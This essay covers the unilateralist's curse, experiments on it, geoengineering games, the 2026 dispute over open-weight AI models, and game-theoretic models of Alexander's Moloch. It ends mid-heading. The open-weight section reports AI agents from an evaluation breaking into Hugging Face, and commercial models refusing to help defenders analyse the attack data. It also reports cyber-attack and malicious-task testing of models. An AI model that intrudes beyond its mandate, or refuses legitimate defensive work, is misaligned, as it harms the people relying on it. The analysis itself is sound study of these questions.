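Juries and auctions are related games, but Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the unilateralist's curse itself in *It Only Takes One*, using eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with 847. In each experiment, everyone who could impose an event shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios from professional life, and members of the public played economic games.

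People often imposed an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative based on their own information, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes declined to impose an event that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people imposed events too often. Fear of responsibility reduced this excess when only a few people could impose the event and they knew that the stakes were high.

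One of the games shows how the required caution grows. *Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation of that experiment, sets out the rules. A reward is in Box A or Box B with equal probability. The group opens Box A unless at least one member imposes Box B, in which case everyone gets Box B. Each member receives a private clue pointing to one of the boxes and is told how reliable the clue is, from 51% to 100%.

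A player alone should impose Box B whenever the clue points to it. In a group, the equilibrium is for each player to impose only when the clue is reliable enough. The required reliability is about 67% for two players, 74% for three, 82% for five, 89% for ten and 97% for fifty. Baldava used data from Lewis and colleagues to approximate the real players' thresholds, which averaged about 76% in groups of three and 77% in groups of fifty. If that approximation is roughly right, people in very small groups are on average about as careful as they should be, but they hardly become more careful as the group gets larger.

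The harm from not adjusting rises quickly. If ten players all use a threshold of 76% and the reward is in Box A, at least one of them wrongly imposes Box B about 45% of the time. With the equilibrium threshold of 89%, this happens about 12% of the time. Real groups would probably err more than 45% of the time, because people's thresholds differ and the least cautious member decides.

In Baldava's version, players also raise their thresholds by 4.4 points when the prize is a dollar instead of a cent. A rational player would not change their threshold, because a larger prize increases the losses from both kinds of mistake in the same proportion. The extra caution is therefore a second bias, in the opposite direction from the first. In a group of three it would take players past the right level, to about 80%, while in a group of fifty it would leave them far below it, so fear of responsibility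 is a poor substitute for reasoning about the other players. It is also weakest in large groups, where the curse is strongest, because each person can share the blame with more potential imposers.

The scenario studies tested professionals who make such decisions, but recorded only what they said they would do. The games involved real choices, but the sums were small. The results of both kinds of study are nevertheless in the same direction, as are those of the jury experiment, in which participants were close to the theoretical prediction in groups of three but too ready to act alone in groups of six.

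### Geoengineering games

Experiments on solar geoengineering concern a different cause of failure from the curse, though they look like tests of it. They examine what Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024) call the "free driver" conjecture: if countries want different amounts of cooling, the one that wants the most will set the level for everybody. The name plays on "free rider", someone who leaves others to pay for something they all want, whereas a free driver pays for something the others do not want.

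In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020), 144 students at the University of Bologna played a game of this kind without being told that it was about the climate. They worked in teams of two, each representing a country, with six teams in each world. Two of the six teams wanted the world's total "production" to be 2 units, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. Each team lost 4 points for every unit it produced and 10 points for every unit by which the world's total differed from the total it wanted.

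Six units is best for the group. Each further unit gives 10 points to each of the two teams that want more, but takes 10 from each of the other four and costs 4 to produce, a net loss of 24. The teams that want 10 units still gain by producing them, so in theory the total should be 10. The students produced 9.8 on average and earned 82% of what they could have together. Teams that wanted the most production earned about 65% more than those that wanted the least.

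Every player in this game knew all the payoffs, so there were no honest mistakes to correct. The teams that raised the total to 10 were right about their own interests and would have learned nothing by asking why the others had held back. The game resembles the unilateralist's curse in that the most eager participant determines the outcome, but that outcome results from conflicting interests, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

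It does provide evidence on the tug-of-war that Bostrom and colleagues thought might follow a reversible act. In half the sessions, teams could also pay to undo production. In theory, this should have brought the total down to the ideal 6, with both sides wasting enough money to leave the group with 67% of its possible earnings. The average total was 5.97, but the total was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds, zero or below in about 23%, and 15 or more in about 16%. The teams ended up with 34% of what they could have earned, well under half of what they kept when nobody could undo production.

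Abatayo and colleagues expected most of the damage to come from escalation, with each side spending more to cancel out the other. Escalation cost the groups 22% of their possible earnings, less than predicted. Large swings in the total reduced earnings by twice as much, because most teams tried to anticipate the others and kept guessing wrong. Teams at the two extremes may have made the swings worse by not escalating fully, since their restraint made them harder to predict. The swings shrank with practice but did not disappear within fifteen rounds. When only two teams faced each other, the swings cost them just 8%.

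## When acting against the group is right: cases and objections

Bostrom and colleagues raise the most obvious objection to their principle of conformity. Dissenters started much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of nearly everyone around them, so it is not clear that the world would be better off if everyone had always followed the principle.

In their 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle has an embarrassing consequence. It seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun. A footnote suggests that the principle might not fully apply to him, because perhaps few others could have done what he did, and perhaps not everyone involved cared only about the common good. The published article drops Galileo and keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret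 official history of the Vietnam War. Many people had clearance to read the papers, and presumably most of them thought a leak would do harm. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have lost it and kept quiet.

### What the historical record can show

People may remember dissent better when it succeeds. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that dissent may have failed more often than it succeeded, but that its successes were more dramatic. One of their less famous cases is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. At first he vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively, though Bostrom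 and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

Alternatively, past scholars may have deferred far too much to authority, so that the curse pushed dissent closer to the right level. In that case the principle could do damage by correcting only one of two offsetting biases, which the draft compares to putting a new boot on the left foot and keeping an old moccasin on the right. Suppose four agents should act only on estimates above 1, and fear of punishment already makes them that cautious. They miss an initiative worth +1 about 6% of the time. If they then learn about the curse and raise the bar by another 1, they miss it 50% of the time, while their chance of wrongly acting on an initiative worth −1 falls from 9% to 0.5%.

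The draft also suggests that humanity may have been lucky in tolerating mavericks, as a gambler can win on an irrational bet. Such luck seems unlikely to last for centuries, but Bostrom and colleagues answer that the separate gambles may have amounted to one large bet on science and innovation, which happened to pay off. This is possible, but we would then have only one outcome to judge from, which makes history nearly useless as evidence for either side.

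These explanations have different practical consequences. If past outcomes were lucky, people should adopt the principle now, but if the curse was offsetting timidity, they should first check whether that timidity remains. Bostrom and colleagues think it may have largely disappeared from science, which now awards prizes for originality.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, takes the opposite view. It lists pressures that still hold people back: the urge to agree with those around them, loyalty to friends, lawsuits, lost funding, and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything. The post adds Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman to the list of beneficial unilateralists, and concludes that people who want to stop an action should argue about its specific harms. It also holds that where caution matters, as with weapons technology,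 most people already understand the danger and well-meaning individuals are a minor part of the problem.

A commenter replies that the curse depends on everyone acting for the common good. Many of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the Pentagon Papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence that silence was best. The same reply applies to Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Tubman, who led people out of slavery. Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, had the job of assessing such warnings, so he was more like a designated decider than a unilateralist. Semmelweis is the hardest case. The other doctors also wanted their patients to live, and many of them rejected his view that washing their hands would prevent deadly infections. But Semmelweis risked little by being wrong, because a hospital can try handwashing on one ward and stop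 if it fails.

Another commenter imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from one guru, while the rest follow many different gurus and all conclude that the first one is wrong. The 90% would win a vote, but the minority has better evidence because its members reached the same answer from different sources. Galileo's opponents, however many there were, may have been like the 90% if they relied on the same few authorities.

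The commenter also worries that people who fear the curse will discourage dissent in thought as well as in action, and so destroy the variety of opinion that makes voting useful. The proposed remedy is "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

### Who belongs to the group

Ellsberg would have lost a vote among people with security clearance, but he might have won one among the American public. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the principle may handle this case if it is applied to a wider group. A wider group also helps with another awkward example in the draft, a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. The cartel survives if each boss defers to the others, but everyone else would prefer the bosses to cooperate less well.

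The agents able to act are usually the easiest group to identify, but a vote among them can give no protection if those who judged the action harmful have given up the ability to act. In the group of five considering an initiative worth −1, a majority wrongly approves it only 3.1% of the time when everyone votes. If everyone who thinks it harmful drops out first, only supporters vote, so the initiative is approved whenever at least one of the five favours it, which happens 57.8% of the time. That is the same rate as if any of them could act alone.

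Including everyone the action affects avoids this, and seems fairer when three agents could act and millions would live with the consequences. Outsiders cannot judge a dangerous secret they don't know, so the draft suggests that the experts who hold it could imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew it. However, an expert who is eager to publish can easily imagine that outsiders would vote in favor.

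A group may also have reason to deny a vote to some agents who are able to act. Suppose four of five nations agree to accept the result of a vote on geoengineering, and the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. The four may reasonably exclude it, because it would influence their decisions without giving up any of its own freedom.

Bostrom and colleagues leave these questions open. That is a serious gap, since the choice of group can reverse the advice, as it does in Ellsberg's case.

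### Armstrong's response

For most decisions, nobody has to solve this problem alone. Armstrong extends his point about drug trials to courts, markets and universities, which can get good results even from biased people. Most new businesses fail, so an entrepreneur whose idea everyone else has rejected should expect to fail too. But society gains from having many people try, so the curse is a poor argument for having fewer entrepreneurs.

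Such arrangements work less well for rare disasters. Armstrong's example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When critics objected, the researchers relied on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge, all of which had developed for ordinary research. Data on rare disasters is also scarce, so estimates depend heavily on the model used and differ widely, which makes the curse worse. If the typical error doubles from 1 to 2, the chance that at least one of five agents wrongly acts on an initiative worth −1 rises from 57.8% to 84.2%.

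Armstrong also asks more of large technology companies than of small ones, because a product that millions of people already like is hard to remove through regulation. He wrote in 2016 that future AI would combine new technology, weak regulation and a small chance of disaster, though the AI of the time did not.

### The dispute over open-weight AI models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run, copy and modify the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let people use the model through a service the developers control.

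In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Lawfare reports that American officials accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and raised the possibility of sanctions. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Anthropic, which develops closed models, published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls the company the most prominent holdout.

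The signatories argue that open weights let startups, hospitals and universities use advanced AI without depending on one supplier, and let many independent teams find and fix flaws. Closed models can also be breached, or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. When attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability.

An incident that month supports them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face's response team asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but they refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events with an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face recommended keeping a vetted model in reserve for such emergencies, which defenders could do without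 the model's weights being public. It did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards.

Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agrees with much of the letter, but he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that it would be irresponsible to publish the weights of a model with expert knowledge of virology, because inexpert attackers could use it to engineer catastrophic weapons. Safeguards in the model would not prevent this, because users can remove them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open-weight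 models from which users have deliberately removed the safeguards. Amodei therefore wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, rather than a ban.

### Does the unilateralist's curse apply?

Both sides appeal to the common good and have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that closed developers stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. Many signatories of the letter sell chips or computing services, or build products on other companies' models. Moonshot has its own reasons too. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the Chinese laboratories originally published their weights to win users, attention and feedback.

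In Commey's model, such incentives can cause a harmful release even when no one makes a mistake. A developer's private payoff is its profit minus the share of the harm it bears. If a release earns 10 and does 100 worth of harm, of which the developer bears 5%, the developer comes out 5 ahead. A more accurate risk estimate would not stop the release, but liability for more than 10% of the harm would. Secrecy can likewise be profitable even where it does not improve safety.

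The states involved also have conflicting interests. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will overtake the United States in AI, and Beijing is unlikely to share that fear. But a pandemic would threaten everyone, and he thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological attacks for its own sake. The assumption of a common interest is therefore much more plausible for biological risk than for market share or military power.

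Independent judgement is also scarce. The letter began with 25 signatories, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). By early August it had 235, including OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), and Google had also joined. The later signatories could see who had already signed. If the 235 companies' errors had a correlation of 0.5, which is only a guess, the companies would be equivalent to about two independent judges.

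Developers' release decisions also influence one another. In 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for extra tests, in which it deliberately trained the model to perform malicious tasks. It then published the weights because it found the model not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives that judgement some support, because leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well as gpt-oss on a test of practical biological knowledge. But Özcan and colleagues object that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so one early mistake can make later models look acceptable. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

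Other companies' restraint is also weak evidence of harm, because a company that keeps its weights private can charge for access.

The number of developers able to release a dangerous model changes over time. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. An ability that only a few companies have today may therefore be available to others within a year. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

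A developer's decision to publish matters most when no one else would publish. In that case, the others' refusals are evidence against publishing, to the extent that they reflect concern about harm. Developers can excuse publishing by saying that someone else will do it anyway, but if that is true, their own choice changes little except the timing.

The timing can matter a great deal, though, and in Commey's model its effect differs between groups. If a group would otherwise obtain an equivalent model at a rate λ per year, the share of its members who still lack one after *t* years, and so gain from a release, is e^(−λ*t*). With Commey's illustrative rates, the share after one year is 39% for sophisticated attackers, 50% for defenders, and close to 100% for casual attackers with no other way to get such a model. Withholding the weights therefore delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers,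 and casual attackers most of all. Whether withholding is better overall depends on how much harm casual attackers could do, which Amodei and the signatories disagree about.

Publication is irreversible, and even the letter concedes that developers cannot control published weights. A developer that waits can still publish later, so uncertainty favours waiting, but only if the delay is put to use. Commey considers giving selected defenders a model a year before everyone else. With the illustrative rates, a typical defender has a 70% chance of being protected before sophisticated attackers obtain an equivalent model. If defenders are slow and attackers quick, the chance falls to 11%.

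Commey also compares this policy with immediate release, with and without safeguards, and with permanent control. Each of the four policies is best under some assumptions. Permanent control is best in 8% of the cases tested when the inputs vary within narrow ranges and in 32% when the ranges are wide, so nobody can use the model to settle the dispute without first measuring the inputs.

Kimi K3 shows what an outside estimate can add. Four days before the promised release, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the results of a joint test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate set of 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of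 break-in, while the best models did so on about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot published the weights on schedule, which made a real but limited offensive tool available, at least in the one field the institutes tested.

A national rule would not have changed that. Bostrom and colleagues warn that when each country follows its own laws, the countries are in a unilateralist situation, and the most permissive one decides for all of them. Amodei likewise says testing would have to be global to be effective. But giving every major government a veto would create the opposite problem, because any one of them could block a model, and the world would lose many useful ones.

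### When the principle gives good advice

The principle is useful when other agents' restraint is good evidence that an action is harmful. Those agents must want roughly the same outcome, have examined the question for themselves, and have no strong private reason to hold back. Ellsberg's colleagues did not meet these conditions. It also matters that the action is hard to undo and that no later check would catch a mistake, which excludes Semmelweis's handwashing. The principle can do harm where people are already too afraid to act.

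An AI developer whose new model can do no more than those already available for download has little reason to defer to anyone. But suppose a developer is about to publish the first model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus. Nobody could recall the model, nearly everyone shares an interest in preventing a pandemic, and commercial pressure encourages a quick release. Even if the developer expects the benefits to be greater than the harms, it should wait until testers with no stake in the release agree.

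## Moloch: the essay's argument and attempts to put it into mathematics

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) asks, "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" The answer in Ginsberg's poem is Moloch. Alexander treats the demon as a figure of speech, which he finds useful because talking about society as if it were a person with plans makes it obvious that society has none.

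He begins with an imaginary country with two rules. Every citizen must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate this, but each expects the others to enforce the rules, so they keep obeying even without a dictator.

### How competition destroys what competitors value

The essay then gives fourteen more examples. The first ten are the prisoner's dilemma, an auction for a dollar bill, fish farms that pollute a shared lake, rats on an overcrowded island, firms in a highly competitive industry, families who need two incomes to buy a house near a good school, the spread of farming, arms races, cancer, and governments that cut taxes to attract business.

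The essay's example of rats on an island shows its argument most clearly. A few rats arrive, find plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until there are ten thousand and food runs short. One sect then gives up art to look for more food. In each generation its members die at a slightly lower rate than the other rats, and eventually no rat makes art. Rats that chose to have small families or ration the island's nuts would disappear in the same way.

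In Alexander's general account, competitors all want more of something, and one of them discovers how to get it by giving up something else of value. Those who make the same sacrifice prosper, and those who refuse die out. Eventually everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up. Alexander expects this to repeat with each new opportunity until "human ingenuity cannot possibly figure out a way to make things any worse".

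The last four examples (education, science, subsidies to corporations, and the American Congress) are milder. In each, something outside the competition, usually social stigma, prevents a race to the bottom, but nobody can improve matters either. Science, for example, would benefit if every researcher adopted better statistical methods, but a researcher who adopts them alone will get fewer striking results than the others.

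### Why the process has not finished

People still make art, so something must be slowing the process down. Alexander gives four reasons.

Sometimes there are more than enough resources for everyone. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it eat as much as they like, until others arrive and multiply. Alexander thinks humanity is living through a similar period of plenty.

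There are also physical limits. A slave owner who gave his slaves no food or sleep would soon get less work out of them, so beyond some point cruelty is no longer profitable.

Competition can also reward people for serving others, which Alexander calls utility maximisation. An Ethiopian coffee plantation has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer wages that Ethiopians will accept. But this protection is fragile, because the plantation can profit by treating people worse if it finds a pesticide that raises yields and makes customers ill without their knowing why, or if five workers apply for every job.

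Finally, people can coordinate by making agreements and punishing those who break them. Governments do this with laws, and students do it by shunning classmates who cheat. Alexander considers this the only good reason of the four because he expects the others to be temporary. But the people who run institutions compete for jobs and votes, so institutions can also fall into traps.

He argues that technology weakens all four restraints, because it keeps creating new ways to gain an advantage by giving something up. Drugs could reduce a slave's need for sleep, and robots don't need sleep at all. A human child takes nine months to produce, but a mind running as software could copy itself fast enough to use up any surplus. Once machines pick the coffee, the plantation no longer has to offer wages that anyone would accept. Better propaganda makes it easier to win votes without serving voters. The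 internet helps people organise, but it also helps them trade in ways that no government can trace.

Alexander sees two likely endings. Someone may build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that pursues an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, at the expense of everything else. Or computer copies of human minds may compete by editing themselves until they care only about work and are perhaps no longer conscious. The economist Robin Hanson has described an economy of such copies, though without Alexander's horror.

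A well-run society could not escape competition by building a wall, because it would still face other societies' armies, diseases and exports. Real kings can't escape it either, because they have to keep their generals and officials happy. A king with absolute power might, but as Alexander notes, his subjects would then depend on his whims.

Alexander's solution is a "gardener", a superintelligence that shares human values and is powerful enough to stop all destructive competition. This requires one AI to get so far ahead that no rival can challenge it, which he thinks possible because an AI that can improve itself might do so very quickly. Its makers must also have given it the right values, which would be difficult because the race to build it would be another competition, and a developer could take less care in order to win.

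### Potential games

The essay contains no mathematics. The forum post *Moloch games* adds some by looking for a quantity that the members of a group increase whenever they pursue their own interests, as if a hidden agent were maximising it.

A potential function V gives a number to every combination of choices. When one player changes its choice and the others keep theirs, V must change by exactly as much as that player's payoff:

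u(s′, others) − u(s, others) = V(s′, others) − V(s, others)

Here u is the payoff of the player who moves, and s and s′ are that player's old and new choices. The same V has to work for every player. Game theorists call a game with such a function a potential game, and the post renames it a Moloch game. Any move that benefits the player who makes it raises V, so players who take turns improving their own positions must eventually reach a Nash equilibrium.

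The standard payoff table has a potential, V, which we can set to 0 when both players defect. If Row switches to cooperating, Row's payoff falls from 0 to −1, so V falls to −1. If Column then cooperates too, Column's payoff falls from 2 to 1, so V falls to −2.

| V | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | −2 | −1 |
| **Row defects** | −1 | 0 |

(The post prints −3 for mutual cooperation, but its own definition gives −2.)

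V is highest when both players defect, although both would prefer that both cooperate. This is a version of Alexander's idea that a group can behave as if it wanted something that none of its members want. The result extends to larger groups. Suppose a filter costs a fish farm 300 a month and makes the lake cleaner, which is worth 1 a month to each of a thousand farms. A farm that installs a filter is 299 worse off, so V is highest when there are no filters, even though each farm would be 700 better off if every farm had one.

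The country of electric shocks also has a potential, V. Suppose it has 101 citizens, that the shocks cost each of them 1 a day, and that a citizen who stops expects to lose 1 for every other citizen who still obeys. Obeying is then better once at least two others obey. If V is 0 when nobody obeys, it reaches its maximum of 4,949 when everybody does, although they would all be better off if they all stopped. Szabó and Borsos (2015), in *Evolutionary potential games on lattices*, call the combination with the highest potential the preferred equilibrium. Under certain rules for how players revise their choices, with occasional mistakes, the group spends most of its time in that combination.

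Some games have no potential V, a case the post describes as a Moloch that does not know what it wants. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The loser always wants to turn their coin over, so after four switches the coins are back where they started. Each switch gains 2 for the player who makes it, so V would have to rise by 8 over the four switches and also return to its starting value, which is impossible.

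### The objection from harmless games

A commenter on *Moloch games* points out that the definition doesn't require anyone to be unhappy. If the payoff for mutual defection rises from 0 to 5 for each player, the game still has a potential and V is still highest when both defect, but mutual defection is now the best outcome for everybody.

Many harmless games have a potential function. Szabó and Borsos show that every symmetric game with two players and two choices has one, and *Linear Representation of Symmetric Games* (2017) extends this to any number of players with two choices each. Players who always receive the same payoff have no conflict of interest, yet their game also has a potential function, because the shared payoff is one.

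The post's author replies that it is more fundamental to ask what a society's incentives push it towards, and that one can ask afterwards whether this is bad for its members. That order is reasonable, but the potential V cannot be used to answer the second question. In the donation game, a player who changes its own choice changes its own payoff only by the cost *c*, so V is −*c* times the number of cooperators and does not depend on the benefit *b*. If *c* is 1, V is the same whether help is worth 100 or 0.5 to the person who receives it. Yet mutual defection is far worse for both players than mutual cooperation when help is worth 100, and better for both when it is worth 0.5, because helping then costs more than it is worth.

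Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) prove a more general result in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*. They divide any game into a potential part, a "harmonic" part made of circular conflicts like matching pennies, and a "nonstrategic" part made of payoffs that depend only on what the other players do. Changing the nonstrategic part does not move the equilibria, but it can turn any game into one where the equilibria in which nobody randomises are exactly the outcomes that are not Pareto-inferior. Whether an equilibrium is a trap therefore depends on payoffs that no player can change by its own choice, and the potential does not include these payoffs.

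One could repair the definition by also requiring the outcome with the highest potential to be Pareto-inferior. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) includes Pareto-inferiority as a separate condition in its general test for coordination failures. The paper acknowledges that a winner-take-all race may not meet this condition, because a competitor who expects to win may prefer the race to shared restraint.

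### The evolutionary prisoner's dilemma

Even a repaired potential game leaves out much of Alexander's account. *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas*, another forum post, observes that the plain prisoner's dilemma does not match Alexander's description of a trap. The two players choose once and the game ends. Neither player discovers a new way to compete or dies out, and conditions do not keep getting worse.

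The post therefore proposes a model from evolutionary biology, in which no individual has to reason or even choose. In a very large population, some individuals always cooperate and the rest always defect. They meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma, and those with higher payoffs have more offspring, who behave as their parents did.

The replicator equation describes how the population changes:

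dx/dt = x(f − φ)

Here x is the share of the population that follows some strategy, f is the average payoff of those who follow it, and φ is the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy's share grows if it does better than average and shrinks if it does worse.

Let x be the share of cooperators, with the standard payoffs. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and gets 1, and otherwise meets a defector and gets −1, which averages 2x − 1. A defector gets 2 from a cooperator and 0 from another defector, which averages 2x. Defectors are always ahead by exactly 1. The average payoff of the whole population is x(2x − 1) + (1 − x)(2x), which simplifies to x. The equation becomes

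dx/dt = x(2x − 1 − x) = −x(1 − x)

This is negative whenever both types are present, so cooperation always declines. The ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) in each unit of time. If 99% of the population cooperates at the start, the decline looks like this:

| Time | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
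| 0 | 99% | 0.98 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| 4.6 | 50% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6.8 | 10% | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 9.2 | 1% | −0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The share of cooperators barely changes at first, because there are so few defectors, but then it falls from 90% to 10% in less than half of the total time. A typical individual is a cooperator at the start and a defector at the end, and earns almost exactly the average both times, but the average has fallen from 0.99 to 0.01. This is what Alexander means when he says that relative positions stay the same while everyone ends up worse off.

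For other values of *b* and *c*, the equation is dx/dt = −*c*x(1 − x) and the average payoff is (*b* − *c*)x. The speed of the decline therefore depends only on *c*, the amount a cooperator could save by defecting, so cooperation disappears as quickly when *b* is a hundred times *c* as when it is twice *c*.

The decline is so reliable because individuals meet at random and remember nothing. The post's author agrees that cooperation can survive if individuals remember past games or mostly meet their neighbours.

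Another difficulty is that the model uses the same payoffs to determine how many offspring an individual has and to measure how much the population loses. In the rat story these are different things. The island holds ten thousand rats both before and after art disappears, so on average each rat is replaced by one other rat in both periods. The rats have lost art, which they cared about but which did not help them survive.

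The equation can represent this if it treats survival and wellbeing separately. Suppose rats who make art have 1% fewer surviving offspring than those who don't. Their share then falls from 99% to 1% in about 900 generations, however much the art was worth to them.

### The frontier between competitiveness and other values

A graph can show the two quantities on separate axes. One is how competitive a society is, meaning how good it is at things like winning wars and making profits, and the other is how well it serves everything else people value. The frontier is the line of points from which no available change can improve one without making the other worse.

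Far from the frontier, many changes improve both. A better plough, for example, feeds people and also helps pay for an army. Such changes become scarcer near the frontier, and on it every gain in competitiveness requires giving up something else. In these terms, Alexander predicts that a society will improve in both respects until it reaches the frontier, then move along it towards greater competitiveness.

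How much a society loses depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose it is a quarter circle, so that competitiveness *k* and other values *v* satisfy *k*² + *v*² = 100. A society at the most competitive point has *k* = 10 and *v* = 0. If it can survive with 1% less competitiveness, *v* rises to 1.4, or 14% of its maximum. With 5% less, *v* is 3.1. On a frontier of this shape, the last small gains in competitiveness require by far the largest sacrifices of other values, so even a little relief from competition lets a society keep much more of them.

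Alexander later wrote about this kind of relief in *Studies On Slack*, where he calls total competition Moloch and its complete absence Slack. He argues that evolution works best somewhere between the two, because a population under constant pressure cannot keep a trait that only becomes useful later. If that is right, giving up everything for an immediate advantage can make competitors less fit in the long run.

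The graph also shows the restraints described in the essay. When resources are plentiful, a society can survive away from the competitive end. The most competitive point still has some *v* if competition rewards plantations for pleasing their customers and workers, or if starving slaves work badly. Technology can move the whole frontier outwards, which allows both quantities to rise for a while.

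But the graph doesn't explain why a society on the frontier should slide towards competitiveness rather than towards its other values. One possible explanation is that whatever competes best will by definition spread. That is the assumption behind the replicator equation, so the frontier picture needs an evolutionary model to explain the slide.

### Which examples fit which model

None of the three versions covers all of Alexander's examples, and *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas* expresses doubt that any single model could.

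| Example | Potential game | Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | Yes | No | No |
| Dollar auction | No | No | No |
| Polluting fish farms | Yes | If clean farms go bankrupt | Partly |
| Rats | Poorly | Yes | Yes |
| Firms that cut wages | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Cancer | Poorly | Until the patient dies | Until the patient dies |
| Arms races | Often | Poorly | Yes |
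| Better methods in science | Yes | No | No |

A potential game has a fixed set of players who choose what to do. That suits fish farmers, but rats and cancer cells do not choose their strategies, and the outcome depends on which of them multiply. The evolutionary model was made for such cases, but it leaves out the fact that the tumour eventually kills the body it depends on.

In a dollar auction, the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay. Each of the two leading bidders would rather raise the bid than lose what they have already offered, so the price can climb far above a dollar. Suppose instead that two people each submit one sealed bid, in whole cents. The best response to a low bid is to bid one cent more, and the best response to a bid of a full dollar is to bid nothing, so no pair of bids is stable. A potential game with a finite number of choices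 always has a stable combination, so the sealed-bid version cannot be a potential game. In the real auction, bids come one after another, and *Moloch games* leaves sequential games as an open question.

Arms races are harder to classify, because the game depends on what the countries want. If each would like to be armed while the other is not, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence would instead be a stag hunt, because it would be so dangerous that each country would do best to hold back as long as the other did too. The replicator equation gives a different result for a stag hunt. With the payoffs used earlier, if a share x of the population hunts stag, stag hunters average 4x and hare hunters get 3, so cooperation spreads once more than 75% of the population cooperates. But countries are few and seldom die out, so an equation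 for a large population with births and deaths is at best a loose analogy for them.

The milder examples fit the evolutionary and frontier versions worst. Alexander does not describe scientific methods as steadily deteriorating or careful researchers as dying out. Science is also not at a frontier where better methods would require giving up something else of value. If all researchers switched together, their results would be more reliable and none of them would fall behind the others. They don't switch because whoever went first would fall behind.

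## Why groups stay in bad equilibria and how they leave

Scientists are in a stag hunt if each would switch to better methods if their rivals did. The group can stay in the bad equilibrium for decades, even though nobody would want to leave the good one.

### The stag hunt with many players

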